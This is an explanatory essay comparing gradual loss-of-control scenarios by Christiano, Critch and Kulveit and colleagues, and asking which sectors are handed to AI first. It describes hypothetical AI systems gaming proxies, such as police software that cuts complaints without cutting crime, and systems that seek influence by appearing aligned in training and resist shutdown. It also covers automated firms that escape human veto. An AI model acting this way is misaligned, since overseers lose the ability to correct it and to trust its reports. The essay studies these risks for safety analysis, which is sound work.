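# Which sectors are handed to AI first in stories of gradual loss of control

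## What a gradual loss-of-control story is

A gradual loss-of-control story describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without any AI system suddenly seizing power. People hand more and more work to AI systems, mostly for good reasons, and eventually find they can no longer steer their society. AI safety researchers have published several such stories. The stories involve specific parts of society (companies, banks, police, legislatures, sometimes armies), so a reader can ask which part is handed over first.

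In a gradual loss of control, there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, described this kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought it was more likely than the better-known sudden takeover, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A sudden takeover would happen at an identifiable time, and at least in principle somebody could notice in time to respond.

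A taxi firm, for example, could lose control this way without anyone intending harm. It gives its drivers a navigation app because the app has live traffic data and the drivers don't. A year later it drops the street-knowledge test for new drivers, since the test puts off applicants and the app makes it pointless. Then the dispatcher retires, and the firm buys software that assigns cars to passengers faster than she did. Each step saves money, and nobody at the firm would call any of them a mistake. After ten years, no one there could run the business without the software, even for an afternoon. If its routes began to favor streets with paying advertisers, the drivers wouldn't know the city well enough to notice. To go back, the firm would have to retrain every driver while competing with a rival that still used its app.

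In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave similar reasons why handovers to AI would last. People who want to take the work back need someone else to do it, and there may be nobody comparably efficient. They may also be unsure whether things are going well or badly. The taxi firm has both problems. Christiano added that AI systems doing most of the world's work could stop people from taking it back, which a navigation app can't do.

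Gradual loss of control means that many small handovers to AI leave people unable to steer society, without any single seizure of power by an AI. These handovers can happen quickly. In the same interview, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI systems that double human productivity and AI systems that make human labor obsolete. The end can also be abrupt, as in the second half of *What failure looks like*, which builds up to a rapid cascade of failures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes such a break part of its definition, in which small disruptions pile up and weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That definition is too narrow to cover the first half of Christiano's post, which has no critical event.

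### Four accounts

Four texts have done much to shape the idea. Christiano's 2019 post describes a society guided by measurable proxies for what people want, such as profit or reported crime, until the proxies no longer match what people want. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, describes automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. A week later Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which industry, finance and the military automate together while every measurement indicates that all is well. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI will weaken this dependence.

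Agreement among these four texts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Christiano wrote two of them, and Critch's post reminded him to publish his 2021 story, which he had drafted some months earlier.

### Delegation and how far it goes

Delegation means letting AI systems do work or make decisions that people did or made before. Its scope is how much people hand over, and two stories that both "automate finance" can differ enormously on that. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and follows it to the levels of driving automation now in use for cars. Four steps are enough for comparing stories. Take the purchasing department of a company that makes water pumps and has to buy steel,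 bearings and motors:

1. Advice. The software ranks the suppliers. A buyer reads the ranking, picks one and places the order.
2. Execution under review. The software drafts the orders and haggles over terms by email, and a buyer checks each order before it goes out.
3. Decision with a human veto. The software picks the supplier and commits the money. The head of purchasing has a day to cancel.
4. Decision with no working veto. The software buys, and nobody in the company can in practice stop it.

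The example isn't far-fetched: Kulveit and colleagues mention the choice of suppliers among the decisions that AI systems could come to make.

The word "working" is crucial in the fourth step, because the company can lose the practical ability to cancel orders while keeping the right to do so. Suppose the software places 4,000 orders a day and the head of purchasing has time to look at twenty. The contracts now interlock, so cancelling one shipment of bearings idles the plant for a week, and the buyers who knew other suppliers have left. The cancel button would still be on the screen and the company's written rules would be unchanged, but the company would have moved from step three to step four without anyone deciding that it should.

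Designers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) face the same difficulty. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. For this role, they ask what happens after someone presses the switch. At the pump company, pressing it stops the plant, which is a strong reason never to press it.

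Their levels describe how a designer sets up an agent, while the four steps describe what people can still do. These can differ. For example, a product with an approval screen is at step four if the office using it approves everything without reading it.

### The order of events and the order of chapters

The order of delegation is the sequence in which people in a story hand sectors over to AI. A writer also has to mention the sectors in some order, and readers often mistake that order for the order of delegation.

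The mistake is easiest to make with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its main chapters deal with the economy, then culture, then states, but Kulveit and colleagues treat these as systems that could each drift away from human interests independently, possibly at different rates. They also think each can influence the others. In the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they write that economic power shapes culture and politics while cultural shifts alter economic and political behavior. Because the systems affect one another, the drift could start in any of them.

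Retellings of the argument tend to add a timeline. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people who want careers that help with large problems, presents the argument in stages that begin "First", "As time moves on" and "Only later". Economic and political leaders adopt AI together at the start, and the example from culture comes last, whereas the paper by Kulveit and colleagues discusses culture before the state. The time words in the profile mostly mark how much control people have lost, and its writers say that many other scenarios are possible. Still, a hurried reader could come away with "economy, culture, state" from the paper or "economy and state, then culture" from the profile, though Kulveit and colleagues don't claim either order.

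The flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reduces a scenario of gradual disempowerment to a single path in which capable AI spreads, people lose paid work, and then they cannot afford basic needs. This makes it seem as if the risk always starts in the labor market.

In shorter texts, too, the order of a list can be mistaken for the order of events. Christiano's 2019 post lists corporations, investors, law enforcement and legislation, in that order, as examples of measurable goals going wrong, but it doesn't imply that the police automate after the investors do. A text supports a claim about the order of handovers only if its author uses time words or makes one handover depend on another. Critch does the latter in his story, where companies abandon human-run banks because the banks have become too slow for them.

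### Stories as evidence

Critch's post does contain a real sequence, but he deliberately plays down its importance. He tells the story once with managers automating their jobs first and once with engineers doing so, and he argues that competitive pressure to produce leads to the same outcome either way, as long as both kinds of work are eventually automated. In his account, companies that automate less tend to fall behind, and this pushes out human control. He takes no position on exactly how fast this could happen.

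Christiano is just as wary of detail, and wrote at the end of the 2019 post, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". For example, society could hand four sectors to AI in 24 orders, before counting variations in dates or countries, so even a person who was certain that it would hand over all four should hesitate to bet on one order. Christiano set his 2021 story in a world he did not expect, where making AI systems do what people want is harder, and society handles AI more competently, than he thought likely.

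In the comments under the 2019 post, Christiano conceded that its first part is "misleading" in one sense, because it covers only the period in which he thinks people could still have acted, and that period might seem quite brief to an onlooker. Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds and lead them to mistake it for the main risk or the only one. An order of events can stick in the same way. The title of Kulveit and colleagues' conference paper begins with "Position", the conference's label for papers that argue for a view.

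Some critics still read these texts as forecasts. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and concludes that such accounts are unlikely to unfold exactly as described. His reading has some support, since Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", which sounds much like a prediction. But his criticism has little bearing on the order in which sectors are handed to AI, because Kulveit and colleagues did not commit to one.

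Jedlička's main objection is that all the feedback in the two papers makes the danger worse and none slows it down. In them, he says, society slides toward catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. If he is right, the process might stall or reverse, and then the order of the handovers would hardly matter.

The older posts do somewhat better here because they include opponents, though the opponents always lose. Christiano imagines populist pushes for reform and states that slow their use of AI, but those states fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's versions, people ask officials to shut down the automated companies, but the officials find that doing so would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Whether competition would beat resistance that reliably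 in reality is an empirical question that stories can't answer. The stories are better evidence of which sectors well-informed writers find it natural to hand over early, and of what those writers think drives the handover.

### Six questions for each account

The same questions bring out where the four accounts agree and where they only seem to:

- Which sectors do people hand over? A sector is a branch of society's work, such as manufacturing, finance, policing or lawmaking.
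- In what order do they hand them over? "All at once" is a possible answer, and so is "the author gives none".
- How far does each handover go, on the scale from advice to decision with no working veto?
- What pressure drives it? Competition between companies and rivalry between states are the obvious candidates, but convenience may be enough.
- What veto do people keep, and could they afford to use it?
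- Where does armed force appear? Police count here as well as defense, which means the armed forces, their command and their procurement.

Armed force needs the most careful reading, because an author who doesn't mention armies may still expect AI to run them. Christiano's 2019 post has only a few sentences on automated militaries, near the end. But two years later he told Filan that, unless people were really careful, AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

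## "What failure looks like": corporations, investors, police and lawmakers steered by metrics

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages on him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behavior and search it for anything that gets his vote. Neither method requires understanding why a message works. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result would show whether the help had succeeded.

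Christiano opens the first half of *What failure looks like* with this example. Trial and error is powerful when people can measure success easily and soon. Machine learning lets them test a huge number of strategies, so he expects it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. He gives five pairs:

- persuading a person, and helping that person find out what is true
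- reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty, and increasing their knowledge
- improving the life satisfaction people report, and helping them live good lives
- reducing reported crimes, and preventing crime
- increasing someone's wealth on paper, and increasing their effective control over resources

In each pair the easy goal is a fair proxy for the hard one as long as nobody pushes on it too hard.

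Tobias Baumann pointed out in a comment on *What failure looks like* that human organizations already chase whatever they can measure, and that a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI in general isn't inherently better at pursuing easily measured goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning as people practice it, which largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. His argument therefore depends on how accurately that describes the way people build AI.

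### Four institutions and their proxies

Christiano applies the argument to four institutions. In each, a proxy that starts out tolerable comes apart from what people wanted.

| Institution | Proxy | At first | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit | Consumers get things they value | Companies manipulate consumers, capture regulators, extort and steal |
| Investors | Wealth in shares | Their companies earn more, and they can spend the gains on changing the world | Advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact |
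| Law enforcement | Complaints, and how safe people say they feel | Complaints fall and people report feeling safer | Police hide their failures, suppress complaints, and coerce and manipulate citizens |
| Legislation | Whether laws seem to solve problems and help constituents | Laws look as if they address real problems | People lose the ability to see problems, and hear ever more convincing stories about where the world is going |

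The early benefits are uneven. Christiano expects people to actually get richer for a while, so the early gains from corporations and investment are real. But he uses the word "seem" from the start when he describes legislation. He also writes that legislation "may" go this way, while he writes "will" for corporations, investors and police.

The investors are the clearest case of people keeping a right but losing the power that came with it. They still have their shares but can no longer get anything done with them, and Christiano puts "own" in quotation marks when he writes about those shares. Two years later, he described a similar figure to Filan, a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never seem to have any effect and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. This is the last step on the scale from advice to decision with no working veto.

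Christiano's post doesn't explain how an institution reaches that point. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, added some detail. He assumed that AI would come to do a very large share of the economy's work, and that the systems running law enforcement might eventually make all the decisions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Clarke's post, thought this treated two periods as one. He expects AI systems to replace individual workers inside institutions while people can still prevent the failure, and thinks it will probably be far too late by the time they replace whole institutions. Clarke agreed that replacing individual workers fits Christiano's story better. If so, people would hand over a police department or a ministry one job at a time, without anyone ever having to approve handing over the whole institution.

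### A police force with invented figures

In a hypothetical city, burglars break into 10,000 homes a year and 60 percent of the victims complain to the police. The police install software that tests changes in how they work and keeps any that reduce complaints.

| Year | What the software changes | Burglaries | Victims who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
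| 1 | Patrol routes | 9,000 | 60% | 5,400 |
| 2 | The complaint form, which gets longer | 9,000 | 40% | 3,600 |
| 3 | Patrols, which move to the districts that complain most | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |

In the first year, the software works as hoped. Better patrol routes prevent 1,000 burglaries, and complaints fall by 600. But the number of complaints is the number of burglaries multiplied by the share of victims who complain, and the software gets credit for lowering either one. A longer complaint form removes 1,800 complaints, three times as many as the new routes, without preventing any burglaries. In the third year, patrols move toward people who complain readily, burglars move toward people who don't, and complaints fall again. Complaints are then 58 percent lower than at the start, but the number of burglaries is the same.

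The software doesn't have to intend any deception for this to happen. It only has to keep what works.

The longer form comes from Donald Hobson, another commenter on Christiano's post, who gave it as an example of a trick people would quickly see through. He thought people would have to patch such a system many times before it found a method they didn't notice. That seems right, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because patching removes only the tricks people notice.

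Police forces have gone wrong in this way without AI. Clarke's example is CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which influences officers' pay and promotion. It made cities much safer at first. Later it led officers to underreport crime, and to raise the activity figures by targeting people of the same race and age as those committing crimes. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke thinks the pressure to meet these targets plausibly left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, though the effect is hard to isolate because other successful reforms arrived at the same time.

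AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026) reports that the city's inspector general reviewed police crime data from 2015 through 2025 and concluded that the department's controls on that data had broken down. The inspector general's report didn't indicate fraud or intent. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* recounts that a separate internal investigation led to the proposed firing of 13 top police officials. Yet violence in the city had dropped sharply. A metric can therefore be unreliable for years while what it measures improves, and outsiders may struggle to distinguish this from the case of the invented city above.

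In both real cases, somebody eventually found out. Clarke worries that this would be harder with AI, because people can more or less follow what others in an institution are doing, while machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that these systems are easier to inspect than humans, though he granted that a single system replacing an entire institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was. Another commenter, Ofer, wasn't persuaded that AI is easier to inspect even in single jobs, because a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, whereas it is much harder to work out why Facebook's algorithm showed a post to a particular user.

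### Why people don't just fix the proxy

Christiano expects that people will, for a while, notice the distortions, improve the proxies and add rules against the worst abuses. He explained to Filan why this might not be enough. Suppose people judge an AI system once a week, and one week it gets a good score by fooling them. They find out the following week, so they start judging it on how things look a month later. This fixes every failure they have seen so far, but the failures that remain are always slower or more elaborate.

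In the invented city, officials might stop counting complaints and pay for a yearly survey of burglary victims, which would expose the longer form at once. The software could then improve its results only by preventing burglaries or by somehow affecting the survey, and affecting the survey is harder. But Christiano thinks that as society gets more complex, people can no longer do the checking themselves, so they give that job to AI systems too and judge those systems by results they can measure.

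Even people who have seen the problem might fail to take control back. Christiano's reasons are that there may be no equally efficient alternative, people may doubt whether anything is wrong, and the AI systems may resist. Clarke adds that people may lose the necessary skills as the schools that taught them close, and that influential people who profit from the systems may lobby to keep them. Individuals face competitive pressure too. A police chief who gave up a biased prediction tool would probably see reported crime rise, and might lose the job over it.

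AI systems can resist people without doing anything dramatic. Clarke imagines an AI police service whose only aim is to minimize complaints by the end of the day. It would gain nothing from a long campaign to change public opinion, but it might give better protection to people who don't file complaints. Shah thought lost skills and resistance from the systems were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck.

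The British colonization of New Zealand is Clarke's closest historical parallel. Māori tribes sold land for guns and metal tools, and each sale made sense because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. They later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought the Māori. The case shows that a group can lose control of its future through trades that leave each member better off at the time. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because the British were people with their own aims.

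Some readers doubted that a society would stay in this state of partial loss of control for long. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Shah thought it plausible that people would use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning, which would help them see through bad proxies. Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would eventually lose nearly everything.

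### Systems that seek influence

The first half of the post describes problems caused by AI systems pursuing the measurable goals people gave them. In the second half, some systems pursue influence, and Christiano compares these to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which all tend to spread unless something holds them back.

Christiano argues that training can select for AI systems that seek influence. Training repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps the versions that score well. Suppose one version understands the world well enough to plan, and wants something that influence would help it get. It needs a good score to be put into use, so it works for one, and training keeps it just as it would keep a version that simply wanted to do the job. One commenter, Erich Grunewald, asked whether this was circular, since training rewards performance on the task, not influence.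 Christiano answered that training doesn't have to reward influence. A system that wants paperclips in the very long run can reason that performing well in training will get it more of them, so it performs well and training selects it.

Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. Influence is useful for many different goals, and the designers' intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seeking systems could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it might settle into roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

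*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later post, draws a finer distinction between systems that want high reward in training and influence-seekers, which it defines narrowly as systems that act to get themselves selected. Developers could in principle tell them apart by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker would take the offer even if it knew the developers would then try to train the behavior away, while an influence-seeker would turn it down to avoid being found out. The post also argues that selection doesn't fully determine a system's motivations, because developers won't optimize AI systems perfectly and much of what a system learned earlier survives.

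Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the bad motivations in current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly centered on doing well in training and evaluations. According to the paper, such systems are in many ways notably safer than patient schemers. That evidence fits the first half of Christiano's post better than the second, since a system motivated to score well is more like the software in the invented city than like a corrupt bureaucrat.

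Influence-seeking AI systems are hard to catch because they can gain influence by appearing to behave well. In the same way, if an employer promotes whoever seems nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for anyone who wants power. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and thinks they work only while the suppressor understands more than the systems it polices. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, people have to automate the policing, and the policing systems may seek influence too.

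### When everything fails at once

Influence-seeking systems would start by being useful, selling services, giving sensible policy advice and helping people feel happy. Occasionally one would fail badly. Christiano's examples are an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defends itself when people try to shut it down. People would deal with these failures one by one, and if they handled them well, they might never get a medium-sized warning.

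Christiano worries about a correlated failure, in which many automated systems fail together. If one taxi firm's software breaks, passengers can call another firm, but they can't if every firm's software breaks at once, along with the software at the hospitals and the power company. He imagines such a failure beginning during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, which puts other systems into situations unlike anything in their training, so they misbehave too. Frightened people make things worse. Christiano thinks society couldn't recover as it might from an ordinary disaster, because the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and would probably be too sophisticated for people to remove.

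Christiano also describes a quiet version, in which police, government bureaucracies and militaries automate until leaders have authority only in name. A general issues an order and the military ignores it. The leaders try to respond and run into the same problem. Shulman complained that Christiano's wording hid the robot armies his story implied. Investors and legislatures, prominent in the first half, play no part in either version.

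Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police each other and make catastrophes less likely. He compared them to today's world leaders. If every leader launched a coup at once, the world might not recover, but simultaneous coups are unlikely because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate and hold each other to the plan.

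Wei Dai replied that AI systems might gain influence faster or more surely through a catastrophe than by continuing to follow the rules. They might expect people to take power back eventually, or they might expect to seize human property in the confusion. People might even hand them more power to deal with the crisis. He also thought the systems wouldn't need much coordination. In China's Warlord Era, many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without any binding agreement. He thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because most would gain nothing they don't already have.

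In response, Ngo narrowed the question to whether the systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could cause one while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually cross that threshold, and Ngo said they probably would, though he was very uncertain. The warlord example supports Wei Dai's point about coordination, but it also supports Ngo's point about power, since those commanders already had troops, while a purchasing system that turned against its owners would have only a purchasing budget.

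More than a year after Christiano's post appeared, Ngo reread it looking for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it "all very vague". He wanted to know whether a failure would be irrecoverable only if AI controlled militaries, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. The post doesn't answer this, and Ngo lowered his confidence in the scenario.

### A list without a timetable

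*What failure looks like* doesn't settle the order of delegation either. Its first half uses a separate "eventually" for each institution, and in its second half police, bureaucracies and militaries become more automated over the same period. Christiano comes closest to linking two institutions when he describes investors growing wealthier because corporations' profits grow, but this doesn't show which of them automates first.

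Readers have to infer an order from measurability, the only principle in the post that could supply one. If trial and error improves fastest where results come back quickly as numbers, AI should outperform people there first, and people should be most willing to hand over that work. Investors see prices change by the second, and companies count their profits every quarter. A police force might count complaints every month, but that count is easier to distort. Lawmakers have opinion polls, and an election every few years. This reasoning puts finance and business first, policing next, and lawmaking last. Christiano's list follows nearly the same order, but he doesn't draw this conclusion, and the match may be an accident.

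The 2026 essay *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* gives the inference some support from outside AI. It argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to see and count, and that people who reason in economic terms often overlook the harm to a group's ability to manage without relying on others. The case for automating a sector with good metrics would therefore look stronger than it is.

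Still, measurability predicts where AI will perform well, not necessarily where people will allow it. A country could forbid automated trading and permit automated policing. Measurability is also a better guide to tasks than to whole sectors. A police force can measure how fast its cars arrive but can't easily measure whether a detective was right to believe a witness, so it might let software dispatch cars years before it let software judge witnesses.

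## The production web: company management first, or engineering first

Readers have to infer an order of delegation from Christiano's 2019 post, but Critch spelled out several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells four versions of a story, numbered 1a to 1d, about a production web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human input. Humanity dies out in all four, and no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

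### The four versions

In version 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that makes software good at language and planning. Several tech companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some conflicts among employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives, because companies that don't use it fall behind.

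Companies close to full automation can negotiate faster and handle more deals at once. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with each other and with a new kind of manufacturer. Its robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together these companies can operate without outside suppliers. One of them develops an "engineer-assistant" that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers with software and robots. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

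As the companies make deals faster, waiting for human-run banks slows them down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators then have no trail of ordinary payments to audit. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Board members worry whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, but they can't tell. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

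Version 1b begins with a coding assistant. Engineers automate their own jobs, sometimes up to the chief technology officer. Companies still have to negotiate with customers and suppliers, so some of them use the coding assistant to build automated negotiators. The same web of companies forms, and one of them develops a "manager-assistant" that decides what to build next and gives instructions to the coding software. The story then continues as in 1a.

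Version 1c starts with management again, but some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and the companies bank with them. Governments demand more detailed reports on what the companies spend and how that spending benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or lose significance.

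Version 1d is much faster. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are run by code. The DAOs look online for deals that companies could profitably make, arrange them by email and take a cut. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict very reliably how human institutions will behave, and many have started their own AI research.

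One DAO sets up anonymous news sites, and from around day 90 some of them leak true information that pushes companies toward deals with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. Work on mines and factories begins within six months. Later in the year a DAO buys controlling shares in real estate companies and starts giving away houses, reaching 100,000 a day by month 12. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices get free cars and sometimes yachts. Almost everyone reads news that DAOs have selected to make DAOs look good, and some religious leaders call the whole thing a miracle.

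| Version | First handover | Later handovers | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Company management | Robotic manufacturing, engineering, then most other jobs in the web | Companies stop using them |
| 1b | Engineering | Negotiation, robotic manufacturing, management, then most other jobs in the web | As in 1a |
| 1c | Company management | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the business |
| 1d | Bargaining between companies | AI research and news, then mining, construction, real estate and farming | Deals use a new digital currency from the start |

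So far, reality looks more like the engineering-first version (1b) than the management-first version (1a). *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a January 2026 LessWrong post that Nora Ammann wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, noted that coding agents were already speeding up software engineering and AI research. Critch would presumably say that the order matters little.

### Why the order isn't supposed to matter

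Critch explains the common ending with a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), his term for a social process that tends to run its course whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Critch adds that persuading the group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to leave. Similarly, he thinks shutting down or fixing one company's AI system could be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete, and might achieve less.

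In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares it to a control loop like a thermostat's, which brings a room back to the same temperature whatever made it cold, so he can write that the pressure doesn't "care" which job goes first. He puts the word in quotation marks because he doesn't want readers to think of the process as an agent. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and they don't all involve trade. The same post, for example, has two short "flash war" stories about countries that threaten each other with annihilation.

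An invented example shows why he might be right about the two jobs. Suppose a pump company takes 30 days to design a new model and its managers take another 30 days to approve it, and software could do either job in a day.

| | Design | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Software does one | 1 day | 30 days | 31 days |
| Software does both | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |

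The first handover roughly doubles the company's speed, and the second multiplies that speed by more than 15. This holds whichever job is automated first, because after the first handover, the job people still do causes nearly all the delay. A company that has automated either its engineers or its managers therefore has a much stronger reason than before to automate the other.

But Critch's claim depends on companies eventually automating both management and engineering. If they do, they end up in the same place almost by definition. Critch could be wrong that competition will get them there from either starting point. Evidence against this would be an industry where companies competed hard for decades and one of these jobs stayed human because the law, insurers or customers insisted. Only qualified people may do certain tasks in accounting, law and medicine, and a commenter on one of Critch's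 later essays suggested extending such rules to keep people in control. If countries with these rules prospered alongside countries without them, version 1c would be wrong about where competition between countries leads.

The order could also matter because it determines who is left to object. If the pump company automates its managers first, it still has engineers who understand the software and might notice a problem, although they may not have the authority to stop it. If it automates its engineers first, the managers still have the authority, but nobody can tell them what the software is doing. If two similar industries automated in opposite orders and people kept a working veto in only one, that would be strong evidence that Critch is wrong. His stories can't provide this evidence because he chose how they end.

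The versions also vary less than they seem to. Critch changes which company job is automated first and what the banks do, but in every version business automates while governments try to keep up. He says more broadly that it doesn't matter how or when governments fall behind, only that they do, but he never tries a version in which the regulators automate first.

A later reviewer on LessWrong doubted another of Critch's assumptions in the post, that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that has no people in it. The reviewer thought more work on the stories could resolve most of these problems. Delays alone wouldn't change the order in which sectors are handed over, but they would give people more time to act between handovers.

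### Governments fall behind without handing anything over

The governments in Critch's stories keep doing their own work at human speed, while the companies they are supposed to supervise get faster. Unlike the police force and the legislature in *What failure looks like*, these governments don't give software the job of collecting taxes, judging cases or writing laws.

In 1a, governments can no longer track the companies once payments move out of ordinary currencies. US courts don't help either, because antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which asks whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and these companies are flooding consumers with cheap goods. In 1c, the new reports let governments see more, but competition between countries weakens their rules, and a shutdown would mean civil war. In 1d, some officials are alarmed, but the DAOs appear to be doing so much good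 that governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic.

The companies reach the last step on the scale from advice to decision with no working veto. The governments delegate nothing, but they also lose a working veto, because the companies they could once have closed down now feed and house their citizens. A state can therefore lose control of its economy without using any AI itself. The stories also leave out automated regulation. Banks get the chance to adapt in 1c, but no regulator buys software that can audit a million transactions an hour. Such software would bring its own dangers, but it might help regulators keep up.

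### Where do the shareholders lose?

In the comments, Christiano asked at what point an automated company stops giving its shareholders the proceeds, and the stories contain no answer. He argued that software that really does what the shareholders want would still automate every job, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as it could, and that none of this harms the shareholders.

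Christiano found the last part of the story especially puzzling. Factories still get electricity while people run out of food and oxygen, but software that served its owners should work just as hard to keep them alive. He asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters tuned to yield productive business practices. Christiano took this to mean that the software had never shared the shareholders' goals. If so, the story is about the familiar problem of getting an AI system to do what its owner intends. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, read it the same way.

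Critch replied by describing how a board with a working veto knowingly gives it up a little at a time. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects it. Then the board notices that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the software to make more decisions alone. Even if the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead because competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch names antitrust law as one obstacle.

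Critch also objected to treating alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want, as a yes-or-no matter. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. By the same arithmetic, if each decision kept 99.99 percent of what the shareholders cared about, a million decisions would leave them with almost nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way.

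Christiano wasn't persuaded. To him, a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants was a paradigm example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to decide who wins. Suppose most investors save 99 percent of their income and one saves 95 percent, spending the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. In a simple model where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31 percent. Even if it halved, the investor would be some 5,000 times richer than before.

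Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he worried that a small advantage might be decisive in the early years. In his example, efficiency becomes the only goal in part of one country's business culture, which makes the country more productive. A rival country feels threatened and copies it. Christiano asked why people who cared about human flourishing and also invested for the future would do any worse. He also doubted that production-minded companies in rival countries would help each other, since an American company that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose business to them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he and Christiano didn't settle the question.

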